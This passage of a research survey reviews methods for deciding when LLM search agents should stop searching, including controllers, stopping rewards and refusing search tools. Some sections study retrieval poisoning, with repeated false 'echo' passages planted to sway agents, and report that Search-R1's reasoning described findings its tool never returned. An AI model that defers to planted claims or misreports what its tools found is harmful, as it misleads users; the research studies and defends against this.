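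Suppose source A would add 0.6 to the expected value of the answer and use three units of resources, while source B would add 0.4 and use one. If each unit is worth 0.3, A uses 0.9 worth of resources to add 0.6, and B uses 0.3 to add 0.4. The agent should use only B. But any cutoff on added value that is low enough to admit B also admits A, because A adds more.

Feng and colleagues built a controller that decides how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it starts a task. The reward is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the tools selected. At each position in the list, the controller learns to compare the reward for stopping there with the best reward it could get by continuing. Training gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward. Looking beyond the next tool matters because a tool may be useless until another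 is added, like the second *Prison Break* source.

The main test used 67 customer-service tasks for an online shop.

| Method | Average payoff, equal costs | Average payoff, varied costs |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| Cutoff on relevance score | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Stop when the tools so far seem sufficient | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Best possible stopping point, with hindsight | 0.513 | 0.450 |

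In live runs, agents with the controller received an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools and completed 67% of tasks. Agents with all seven tools completed 58%, but the difference could be due to chance.

The controller can't respond to conflicting evidence, because it chooses before any tool returns a result. Its lesson still applies to agents that stop at a fixed level of confidence, since the same confidence can justify checking the broadcaster's schedule but not another ordinary page.

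### Scoring each action against the budget

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, control the search while it is under way. Before each step, their software scores three actions: searching, looking for a missing link in a multi-part question, and answering. In simplified form, the score is

score = max( 0, progress + structure − budget penalty ) / cost

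Progress is an estimate of how much the action would help. The structure term covers features such as a missing intermediate fact or a search that is repeating itself. The penalty lowers the score for searching as the budget runs down. After applying some safeguards, such as a block on answering too early, the controller picks the highest-scoring action and instructs the model to carry it out.

In a second stage, after the search ends, the software compares the agent's answer with a refined version built from the same evidence. It uses the refined version only when the change is a low-risk correction, such as changing "yes" to "no" or completing a name.

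Fang and colleagues call the score a value of information, but they calculate it from fixed weights on features of the search instead of averaging over what the next source might contain, as the formula for EVSI requires. Dividing value by cost can also rank sources differently from subtracting cost from value. In the earlier example of a tie, an ordinary page was worth 0.30 and cost 0.02, while the schedule was worth 0.45 and cost 0.10. The page has more value per unit of cost (15 against 4.5), but the schedule has more value after subtracting cost (0.35 against 0.28). A ratio makes more sense if the agent has many other good uses for its budget.

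The tests used four sets of multi-step questions and tight budgets, from one tool call and 100 tokens of output to three calls and 500 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the controller scored highest in 7 of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and tied for the lead in two more. At a budget of two calls and 300 tokens, it averaged 0.52 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.41 for the tree-search method it builds on, from *Spend Less, Reason Better*. Without the budget penalty, the controller averaged 0.38, so most of the benefit came from tracking the budget. Results with the larger Qwen3.5-122B were more mixed.

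None of the search-stage signals directly measures disagreement between sources. The controller might treat a conflict as unresolved evidence, but it might also stop because a candidate answer is well supported. The second stage checks for signs of contradiction, but it can only choose between two answers and can't search for a third source.

### Ending or extending a search by its usefulness

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, measure what each search contributed. Their utility score is a weighted average of two quantities:

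- **Novelty:** how different the retrieved text is from what the agent had already retrieved.
- **Effectiveness:** how much the new evidence raised the probability the model gives to the correct answer, with any fall counted as zero.

If utility stays low for several searches in a row, the controller prompts the agent to stop. If the agent tries to answer while utility is still high and it still gives the correct answer a low probability, the controller prompts it to search once more. The standard version needs the correct answer, so it works only in training. The researchers gradually withdraw the prompts, and the finished agent decides on its own whether to keep searching.

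With Qwen2.5-3B, the trained agent answered 41.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 32.5% for *Search-R1*. Removing the stop and continue instructions from training lowered accuracy to 38.0%, so they account for about three points of the gain. Other parts of the method also help, especially a feature that shows the agent short extracts first and lets it expand the useful ones.

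The agent was more accurate when it decided when to stop than when the researchers forced one more search or removed the last one. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy was 40.2% when the agent stopped by itself, 38.1% with an extra search and 29.4% without the last one. On the simpler Natural Questions, the figures were 53.3%, 51.8% and 40.1%. These are averages, so an extra search may still have helped on some questions.

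Conflicting evidence can distort both parts of the utility score, novelty and effectiveness. "The season premiered on April 4" and "the season premiered on May 30" are nearly identical as text, so the second page may score low on novelty even though the agent needs to see it. If the second date is correct, it raises the effectiveness score and encourages more searching, but if it is false, it adds nothing. The controller can tell these cases apart in training because it has the correct answer. After training, the agent has to decide whether to check without knowing which date is correct.

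### A guarantee based on repeated answers

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision to stop searching on how consistently a model answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

1. After each round of retrieval, the model answers the question 15 times, and software groups answers with the same meaning.
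2. If the answers agree closely enough, the search stops. Otherwise the model retrieves more, up to a fixed number of rounds.
3. The method returns every answer that appeared often enough. If it has used all its rounds, it can add "Can't Answer" to the set.

The researchers set the thresholds using questions with known answers. They divide the permitted errors between rounds, so easy questions can end early without using up the whole allowance. A permitted error rate of 10% guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the set contains the right answer if the model ever produced it, or "Can't Answer" if it didn't.

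This assumes that the new questions are exchangeable with those used to set the thresholds, which roughly means they come from the same mix. If someone starts planting false pages after the thresholds are set, the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions. If 5% of questions involve conflicting sources, the method could fail on all of them and still reach 90% overall by succeeding on 94.7% of the rest.

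In tests with three small models on five question datasets, the method met its target at nearly every error rate tried. With Qwen3.5-9B on HotpotQA, it cut the average number of retrieval rounds from 3 to 2.56, but the sets it returned contained 10.75 answers on average. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, they averaged more than 43. A set that large is of little use to most people, even if it is guaranteed to contain the right answer. With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the sets averaged only about two answers.

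Of these controllers, this one is the most likely to respond to conflict, though only indirectly, because it measures the model's uncertainty. If two contradictory pages make the model alternate between dates, its answers will differ and the search will continue. But the search will stop if the model gives the false page's date all 15 times. In the experiments with planted pages, uncertainty was often low even when the sources disagreed.

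### A search tool that can refuse

Search tools usually return their best matches even when none answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when a tool reports that it found nothing reliable. They took 557 questions and removed the articles containing the answers from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They knew which questions had become unanswerable, so they could make the tool report finding nothing reliable on exactly those.

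The table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over two question sets. The prompt instruction was to answer "unknown" if the results didn't support an answer. The first kind of refusal was a message that the tool had found no reliable results. The second added a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown".

| Agent | Ordinary results | Prompt instruction | Refusal with explanation | Refusal with suggestion |
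|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not run | 1% | 5% |

For the first three agents, refusals worked much better than the prompt instruction. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the prompt and mostly answered from memory after a refusal. They were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on at most 43%. By the earlier scoring rule, these answers were worth giving as long as the penalty for a wrong one was less than about 0.9 times the credit for a right one. Ignoring the refusal was therefore not clearly a mistake, unless the user wanted only answers with sources. Search-R1's behavior is harder to defend, because in 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning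 described a finding that the tool had never returned.

Refusals also changed how much some agents searched. On one question set, Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 searches to 4.3, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. On the other, Qwen3-8B went from 1.4 to 4.1 when the refusal included the explanation, but only to 1.7 when it also suggested answering "unknown". The wording of a refusal can therefore determine whether an agent tries again or gives up after a failed search.

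In practice, a tool has to detect its own failures. With Qwen3-8B, a low-compute detector based on relevance scores refused to answer only 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets. A language model acting as judge refused 61% and 71% of them, but it also refused roughly 30% of the answerable questions.

A refusal deals with missing answers, as does the enforced rule that ends a search after five useless results. Two pages with different premiere dates are both relevant, so a detector of irrelevant results should let them through. A tool could instead attach a note that its results disagree. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't test this, but they did place a low-confidence warning above the ordinary passages. The warning raised average abstention in the first three agents only from 24% to 29%, so a note about disagreement might also have little effect if the agent can still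 read an answer below it.

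## Training agents to stop at the right time

Training can change an agent's judgment about when to stop, whereas prompts and controllers influence stopping without changing that judgment. The usual outcome reward trains this judgment only indirectly, because a right answer earns the same reward however many searches led to it. *SAAS* (2026) followed an agent through such training and found that the share of redundant search steps kept rising, approaching 50%. A fixed penalty for each search didn't reliably solve the problem, because the right stopping point shifted as the agent's abilities changed. Researchers have therefore tried to train the stopping decision more directly, mostly on questions whose sources agree.

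### Searching too much and too little

Over-search means searching when the agent already has enough information to answer, and under-search means answering when it doesn't. Over-search wastes effort and can lead to errors, as in the earlier question about Atlantis. Researchers can't directly observe whether an agent has enough information, so each study needs a proxy for it.

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined each step of a run separately. If the agent had searched, they asked it to answer that step's sub-question using only its memory and the preceding text, and counted the search as unnecessary if it succeeded. By this measure, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its searches, and a similar agent called R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2%. In steps without a search, Search-R1 was wrong 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%. The researchers treat these errors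 as cases where the agent should have searched, but some may have been reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed.

In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents before each search and made them answer the whole question. They counted a correct answer at that point as over-search, and a wrong answer after an agent stopped by itself as under-search. Training Qwen2.5-7B with an outcome reward raised its accuracy on HotpotQA from 19.7% to 40.7% and cut its under-search rate from 71.7% to 54.3%, but its over-search rate rose from 17.1% to 30.2%.

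A higher over-search rate doesn't always mean more searching. The 14B version of the model made a third fewer searches after training, yet its over-search rate rose from 22.0% to 29.3%. An agent that gets better at answering is more often right when interrupted, so a larger share of its searches counts as unnecessary. Guessing can also inflate the rate. The rate was 73.8% on questions that compare two things, where a guess has a good chance of being right, and 31.9% on questions that require a chain of facts.

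Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, judged the evidence instead of the answer. Their benchmark, SeekBench, used GPT-4.1-mini to label whether the evidence was clear and sufficient at each turn of 28,493 runs. The untrained model answered without ever having clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The opposite error, having good evidence but never answering, rose with training from 3.0% to 8.5%.

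On HotpotQA, *To Search or Not to Search* also found that accuracy kept rising with more rounds of searching, but the gains shrank markedly after about three. This is unsurprising, since most HotpotQA questions need only two or three searches, according to *FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025). But these gains are averages over many questions, so they are a poor reason to stop after three rounds if the third has just produced a contradiction.

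### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues noticed that runs with more confident search queries tended to end in better answers. They therefore gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was right and the model had assigned a probability above 0.4 to every token of its queries. They compared this with continued training on an ordinary outcome reward, starting from the same 3B agent. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 34.4% with the confidence requirement and 30.9% without it. The requirement also reduced over-search slightly (19.9% against 21.1%) and under-search more (34.7% against 42.0%).

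Confidence in the wording of a query is different from confidence that a search will help, though. An agent that has read two conflicting pages may be unsure what to search for next. If its low-confidence query finds the decisive source and leads to the right answer, this reward is still zero.

### Paired histories in CaRT

An agent that learns from examples of good stopping can learn the wrong cue. If the examples tend to stop late, it may learn to stop when the transcript is long. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CaRT* with pairs of histories that are almost identical but call for opposite decisions. They tested this mainly on medical diagnosis, where one model questions a simulated patient and another decides when the first has asked enough.

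1. After each question and reply, a diagnostic model attempts a diagnosis 50 times. Its success rate is the share of attempts that match the known diagnosis.
2. The researchers look for a reply that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The history ending there is labeled "stop".
3. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, repeating this until the success rate is below 30%. The new history is labeled "continue".
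4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each label, and Qwen2.5-3B learns to produce the explanation and then the decision.

The model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. Training on the pairs instead made it much more likely to stop just after the decisive reply. The full method also led to more correct diagnoses than always asking a fixed number of questions, when both asked the same number on average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which differed from the training cases, but there the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than asking a fixed number of questions.

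The benefit of the explanations is less clear. In a test on 102 histories, the untrained model chose correctly 56.7% of the time, the model trained on pairs alone 84.9%, and the model trained on pairs with explanations 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations help the model generalize, because a simple classifier using its internal activity reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when the model was trained without explanations. But they tested the classifier on only about 30 histories, so the difference could easily be chance.

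### Learning what another round is worth

*Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) trained a small separate model to make the comparison that the theory recommends. After each round of retrieval, the model uses the question and the documents to predict how good the answer will be if the search stops and if it continues.

To create training data, the researchers ran each question for ten rounds, generated eight answers after every round, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the known answer. The average score at a round is the value of stopping there. The value of continuing is initially the best score at any later round of the same run. As training proceeds, this value depends more on the model's own forecasts for the next few rounds.

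The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the known one, using Llama-3.1-8B to search and answer.

| Question set | Always ten rounds | Llama prompted to decide | Stop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.5% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| HotpotQA | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.9% | 64.9% | 68.2% |

Stop-RAG searched less than the ten-round version but more than the prompted one (8.6 rounds on MuSiQue, against 7.6 for the prompted version), so part of its advantage over prompting came from searching longer. When Park and colleagues added it to CoRAG, a system trained to answer after a fixed number of rounds, accuracy fell slightly on HotpotQA and rose by at most 0.6 points elsewhere.

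The scores include no penalty for searching, so stopping early helps only if further documents make the answers worse. That evidently happened with these models, although by Good's theorem an ideal reasoner would never expect evidence gathered without penalty to make its answers worse.

Taking the best later score also overestimates the value of continuing, because an agent can't know in advance which round will be best. Suppose the *Prison Break* agent has read one source, can read two more, and keeps its first date unless both contradict it. The best later score averages 0.928, but the agent's chance of being right after all three sources is only 0.896. Giving the model's forecasts more weight should reduce this bias. Park and colleagues also tune how much the estimated value of stopping must exceed that of continuing before the search ends.

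### Aligning the decision boundary

*To Search or Not to Search* also uses its interruption test to create training data. If an interrupted agent answers correctly, the preferred history is one in which it answers at that point, and the rejected history is the original, in which it searched. If the agent's final answer was wrong, the preferred history is one in which it receives an instruction to search again. The researchers built 20,000 such examples and used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one.

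The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA.

| Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 40.7% | 2.64 | 30.2% | 54.3% |
| Plus both kinds of pair | 41.4% | 2.57 | 27.9% | 53.7% |
| Plus over-search pairs only | 41.2% | 2.41 | 26.0% | 55.9% |
| Plus under-search pairs only | 40.9% | 2.86 | 33.2% | 46.3% |

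Using both kinds of pair improved every measure, but only a little. Across two model sizes and three question sets, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.1 points. In the last row, under-search fell by eight points while accuracy hardly changed, which is puzzling because the study identifies under-search by wrong answers. A fall in the measured error rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become more reliable.

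### Rewarding a stop near the best point

Java and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. It first learned to search widely by imitating long runs, most of which had no option to finish. Reinforcement learning then taught it when to stop. The best stopping point, *h*\*, is the first search by which the agent has collected enough of the documents known to support the answer. For an agent that stops after *h* searches out of a maximum of *B*, the method calculates

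Δ = |*h* − *h*\*| / *B*

An agent that stops exactly at the best point, *h*\*, earns the maximum reward, plus a bonus that is larger for questions needing more searches. If it stops later, it earns ln((1 − Δ)/Δ), kept within fixed limits. For example, with a maximum of six searches and *h*\* = 2, the reward is 1.61 for stopping after three searches, 0.69 after four, 0 after five and −0.69 after six. An agent that stops before collecting enough documents never earns more than zero.

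The comparison below includes a simpler method: training the model to imitate runs in which the agent chose when to stop. Each cell gives the average number of searches and the share of correct answers.

| Question set | After learning to search widely | Imitating ordinary stopping | After the stopping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.99; 67.7% | 2.07; 67.7% | 2.05; 68.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.99; 47.6% | 3.13; 48.5% | 2.95; 48.9% |
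| MuSiQue | 5.93; 30.1% | 3.25; 29.8% | 3.02; 33.7% |

The stopping reward cut searches by half or more without lowering accuracy, but imitation produced most of the same reduction. The reward was clearly better only on MuSiQue. The agent searched more on harder questions, averaging 3.1 searches on MuSiQue questions that needed two steps and 4.2 on those that needed four. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder research test, it averaged between 8 and 11 searches and answered about 21% of questions correctly. A larger version of Search-R1 averaged 1.7 searches there and answered 11% correctly.

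### Paying for each inspection

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) build tasks from mathematical problems with computable solutions. They reward the agent for its final payoff after all costs and don't label whether it has enough evidence. In one task, the agent can pay to inspect any of 14 options before claiming one.

Before training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found an option worth 93.29 after a few inspections, but inspected all 14 options before choosing it. The inspections cost 134 in total, for a net value of −40.71. The trained model chose the same option after eight inspections costing 27, for a net value of 66.29. Its reasoning was an ordinary-language version of the value-of-information argument: more inspections would be worthwhile only if they revealed something dramatically better, which seemed unlikely.

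The researchers chose this pair of runs as an illustration. Across 100 tasks of this type held out from training, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, where 0 means inspecting everything and 1 means making the best choice with hindsight. The score rose much more, from 0.350 to 0.767, in a related task where the agent sees options one at a time and can't return to an earlier one. In the inspection task, every inspection reveals an option's true value, so the agent never has to decide whether to believe what it finds.

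### When a right answer is a poor label

CaRT, Stop-RAG and *To Search or Not to Search* all use a known right answer to judge whether the agent had enough evidence. But an agent can be right on weak evidence. If two equally good sources give different premiere dates, an agent that has to answer before searching further will pick the right one half the time. In those cases, the training will treat another search to settle the conflict as a mistake, even though it would have been worthwhile.

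Suppose an agent in the *Prison Break* example is equally likely to search or answer, and training creates one preference pair from each apparent error. The pair favors answering if the agent searched but would have been right without searching, and favors searching if the agent answered wrongly.

| Evidence so far | Next source | Pairs that prefer answering | Chance of being right now | Chance after the next source |
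|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary page | Broadcaster's schedule | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two pages that disagree | Ordinary page | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If each search deducts 0.05 points, the agent should search in both cases. But four-fifths of the pairs in the first case train it to answer, and the pairs in the second case cancel out. This happens because every pair counts equally, even though an unnecessary search loses 0.05 points and a wrong answer loses a full point.

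Averaging scores, as Stop-RAG does, avoids this problem because it preserves the size of each gain or loss. When Park and colleagues replaced the predicted values with a yes-or-no label for whether stopping was better, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 33.3%, lower than the accuracy from always running ten rounds.

Training may not teach an agent to keep searching after it finds a false page that clearly states an answer. If the training data included such a page, the known answer would correctly mark it as insufficient, but the agent doesn't see that label when it decides whether to stop. It has to rely on features it can observe, and in ordinary question sets a page that clearly states an answer is nearly always right. If such pages were right 98% of the time, searching further could raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, so even a well-trained agent would learn to stop.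 CaRT could strengthen this habit, because a page that states the answer is the kind of evidence that produces a sudden jump in success. An agent trained this way might do very badly on *DRNOISE*, where the only page that states an answer is false. Training on false claims could change what the agent learns, provided it can find some sign that distinguishes them from true ones or a better source to check.

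*FrugalRAG* partly avoids the problem because it judges sufficiency by known supporting documents, so neither a lucky guess nor a false page counts as sufficient evidence. But once the agent has those documents, the reward discourages more searching, even if the agent has also read a false page and can't tell which to believe. The model that labels evidence for SeekBench would probably mark two contradictory pages as unclear, but it could still mark a single false page as clear and sufficient.

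*SeekerGym* (2026) offers a stopping signal that doesn't depend on a right answer when the agent stops. It asks models to estimate how much of the relevant information they have found. The raw estimates were imperfect, but they became usable for deciding when to stop after a statistical correction based on cases where the true share was known. An agent could use such an estimate to recognize that it has seen only one side of a dispute, though not to tell which side is right.

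### Whether fewer searches means less checking

Verification looks wasteful whenever the first answer was right. In the *Prison Break* example, checking the schedule after one ordinary page leaves the answer unchanged more than three-quarters of the time, and under a reward for brevity, all of those checks would count as unnecessary. The preference-pair experiment gives some evidence that such a reward could make agents stop too early, since training on over-search pairs alone raised the under-search rate on all three question sets. However, the increases were small, and accuracy still improved slightly.

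*KARL* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions from document collections, found that some searches made after an agent had found the answer checked that the answer met every condition in the question. Reinforcement learning appeared to preserve these checks while reducing redundant ones. However, in some runs, trained agents committed to an answer on partial evidence. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, made the opposite mistake on one question. It kept verifying until it had used all 200 permitted steps, and never answered.

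*KnowGPO* (2026) tested whether its training shortened searches indiscriminately by comparing its agent with one trained by a standard method. On questions that only the KnowGPO agent solved, it averaged 9.83 turns and the standard agent averaged 11.55. On questions that neither solved, the KnowGPO agent averaged 10.85 turns. This is consistent with searching longer when evidence is scarce, but the questions are grouped by outcome, and runs that go wrong tend to be longer anyway. In one example, the standard agent found the right answer, continued for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one. Without knowing the right answer, an observer could not distinguish that run from one in which further checking had corrected a mistake.

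Most of these training experiments used small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may need a different correction. On shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026) where the best product was deep in the results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort failed 50 runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable but inferior product. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on writing software documentation. In 33.1% of submissions, the agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, they stopped at the first plausible place to edit and left other affected pages out of date. Rewarding agents like these for shorter searches would probably worsen their main problem, which is stopping too early.

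## Training agents to check further when sources disagree

*EchoSpec*, by Yang and colleagues, adds repeated false claims to the sources and trains agents to keep searching despite them. It first audits agents that never had this training.

### What outcome rewards teach

Each of the 1,114 questions in the audit needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers kept the primary evidence, the passage that states the answer, in the searchable collection throughout. They also added up to eight echoes, which are short passages that state the same wrong answer without any support.

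Eight echoes overturned 58–73% of the correct answers given by five ordinary models and seven agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, a single echo overturned 29–48%. Larger models did no better. The deference rate was 63% for the 32B version of Qwen2.5 and 61% for the 7B version. These rates rest on fairly few questions, because the agents in the main comparison answered only 17–26% correctly before the researchers added echoes.

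Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches on the original collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. The true and false echoes differed only in the answer, so it appears that Search-R1 stopped because it had found a stated answer and that contradiction had little effect. The same may be true of GPT-5.4, which searched less in *DRNOISE* after the researchers added a false page, but *DRNOISE* did not compare true and false additions, and Search-R1 is a much smaller model.

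Yang and colleagues studied three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. With eight echoes present, the agents adopted the false answer on 25–34% of questions when they had retrieved the primary evidence and on 70–85% when they hadn't. The echoes filled the top search results, so the share of runs that reached the evidence fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main failure is in finding evidence. That seems broadly right, although runs that found the evidence may have involved easier questions, and 25–34% is still high for an agent that has the decisive passage.

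Training with outcome rewards also made the model abstain less often. When the researchers deleted the primary evidence, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions. After 100 steps of training with an outcome reward, it abstained on 3–14%, as the theory predicts when wrong answers carry no penalty. But the untrained model, like the others tested, abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

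### Five changes to the collection

*EchoSpec* trains agents on the original collection and on five altered versions of it. Each version has a known right response.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary evidence | Original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | Original answer |
| Add echoes of the true claim | Original answer |
| Edit the primary evidence to state another answer | New answer |
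| Delete the primary evidence | Abstain |

An agent can't do well on all five by always trusting or always distrusting repeated claims, because true and false ones look alike. It has to find the primary evidence and follow it. This addresses the earlier worry that ordinary training gives an agent no reason to doubt a page that clearly states an answer. But the training assumes that the primary evidence is correct. The fourth change teaches the agent to follow an edited record, so anyone who falsified the record would probably fool it.

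Agents rarely search past the first claim by themselves, which leaves reinforcement learning with little good behavior to reward. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with demonstrations:

1. Qwen2.5-32B attempts the training questions with the help of a note that names the articles leading to the evidence. The note tells it to look up the people and things in the question instead of the claimed answer.
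2. The researchers keep a run if it reached the evidence and gave the right answer. If they had deleted the evidence, they keep it if the model abstained after at least three searches.
3. They discard runs that took a shortcut, such as searching for an article title that hadn't yet appeared in the question or the results.
4. They remove the note, and a smaller model learns to imitate the remaining 3,582 runs.

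For one test question, agents had to find the year when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered publishing. Eight echoes gave the wrong year, 1890. Search-R1 read three of them and answered 1890 after one search. The *EchoSpec* agent noticed an article saying that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, searched for Hearst, and found the correct year, 1887, on its third search.

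### The reward

The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is deleted | 1 |
| Right answer, primary evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The lower reward for an answer without evidence discourages guessing. The agent also earns a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary evidence and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer.

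If the agent knows that the question is answerable, it should answer when its credence is above 0.09 with the evidence in hand, or 0.29 without it. These thresholds are low, but the possibility that the evidence was deleted raises them. Suppose the agent hasn't found the evidence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it was deleted, and that its best guess has a 50% chance of being right if it wasn't. Guessing then has an expected reward of about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for abstaining.

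A standard training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), would distort this reward. In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model attempts an answerable question six times, abstaining twice and answering incorrectly four times.

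| Quantity | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.067 | −0.667 |
| Abstention, relative to the average | +0.067 | +0.667 |
| Wrong answer, relative to the average | −0.033 | −0.333 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.471 |
| Abstention, after dividing | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The usual version of the training method divides differences from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Making the penalty ten times larger multiplies both by ten, so the division cancels the increase, and a tiny penalty pushes the model toward abstaining as hard as a huge one. This cancellation is exact only in groups with no right answers, but such groups are common on hard questions. With a penalty of 0.1, the usual version led models to abstain on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues subtract the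 average but don't divide by the standard deviation.

### How well it worked

The table gives results for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns are for eight false echoes, and the last is for deleted evidence.

| Agent | Deference rate | Runs that reached the evidence | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Outcome reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
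| Penalty for wrong answers, no demonstrations | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Full *EchoSpec* | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| Search-R1, forced to search three times | 55.5% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 0.1% |

*EchoSpec* more than halved the deference rate that outcome rewards produced. Deference rates were similar with a smaller Qwen model (30.4%) and with Llama-3.1-8B (30.6%).

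The last row shows that forcing an agent to search more isn't enough. With eight echoes, the forced agent averaged 3.18 searches and reached the evidence slightly more often than *EchoSpec* did, but its deference rate was nearly twice as high. Agents use some extra searches only to confirm a claim they have already seen. On a question about who wrote a song, the echoes named Tim Hanseroth instead of Phil Hanseroth. In an ordinary run, Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", learned that he was a songwriter for the right singer, and gave him as the answer.

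*EchoSpec* also seems to have changed how the agent treats claims, so better searching explains only part of the improvement. When the agent had the primary evidence, its deference rates on the two test sets were 6% and 13%, compared with 25–34% in the audit. Without that evidence, they were 32% and 57%, compared with 70–85% in the audit.

The demonstrations mattered more than the details of the reward. Removing the penalty, the evidence condition or the bonus left deference between 29% and 31%. Without the penalty, though, the agent abstained on only 20.6% of questions with deleted evidence. When the 7B model learned from its own demonstrations instead of the 32B model's, deference rose to 51.5%. Most of these variants had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

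The full method's accuracy remained low, at 27.3% without echoes and 16.7% with eight false ones. It also made less use of true claims than Search-R1. With eight true echoes, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Search-R1. If every question came with eight echoes, Search-R1 would give more right answers as long as more than about 44% of the repeated claims were true. That share is probably much higher on the real web, so the case for *EchoSpec* depends on whether wrong answers do enough harm to justify its caution.

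The agent also did worse when different models wrote the training and test echoes. Its deference rate was 38.8%, compared with 19.0% when the same model wrote both.

The agents still often abstained when the evidence was intact and answered when it had been deleted. The Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of questions with intact evidence, a gap of only 9.8 points. The gap was 27.5 points (52.5% against 25.0%) in the single training run with Llama.

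### Rewarding abstention on hard questions

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set a different reward for abstaining on each question. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an ordinary trained agent answers the question correctly. If that success rate is *p*, then

reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the agent should answer if it puts its chance of being right above the reward for abstaining. The researchers treat any success rate below 5% as 5%. They call γ the "courage" factor because lower values encourage answering. When γ is 0.2, the value they prefer, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.02 at 90%. During training, the method lowers the rewards for abstaining if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises them if it abstains less often.

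On three sets of multi-step questions, this raised the share of given answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2% to 52.9%. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 15% of the credit for a right one. A fixed reward was much harder to use. With a reward of just 0.05, a model without prior demonstrations abstained on 99.9% of questions.

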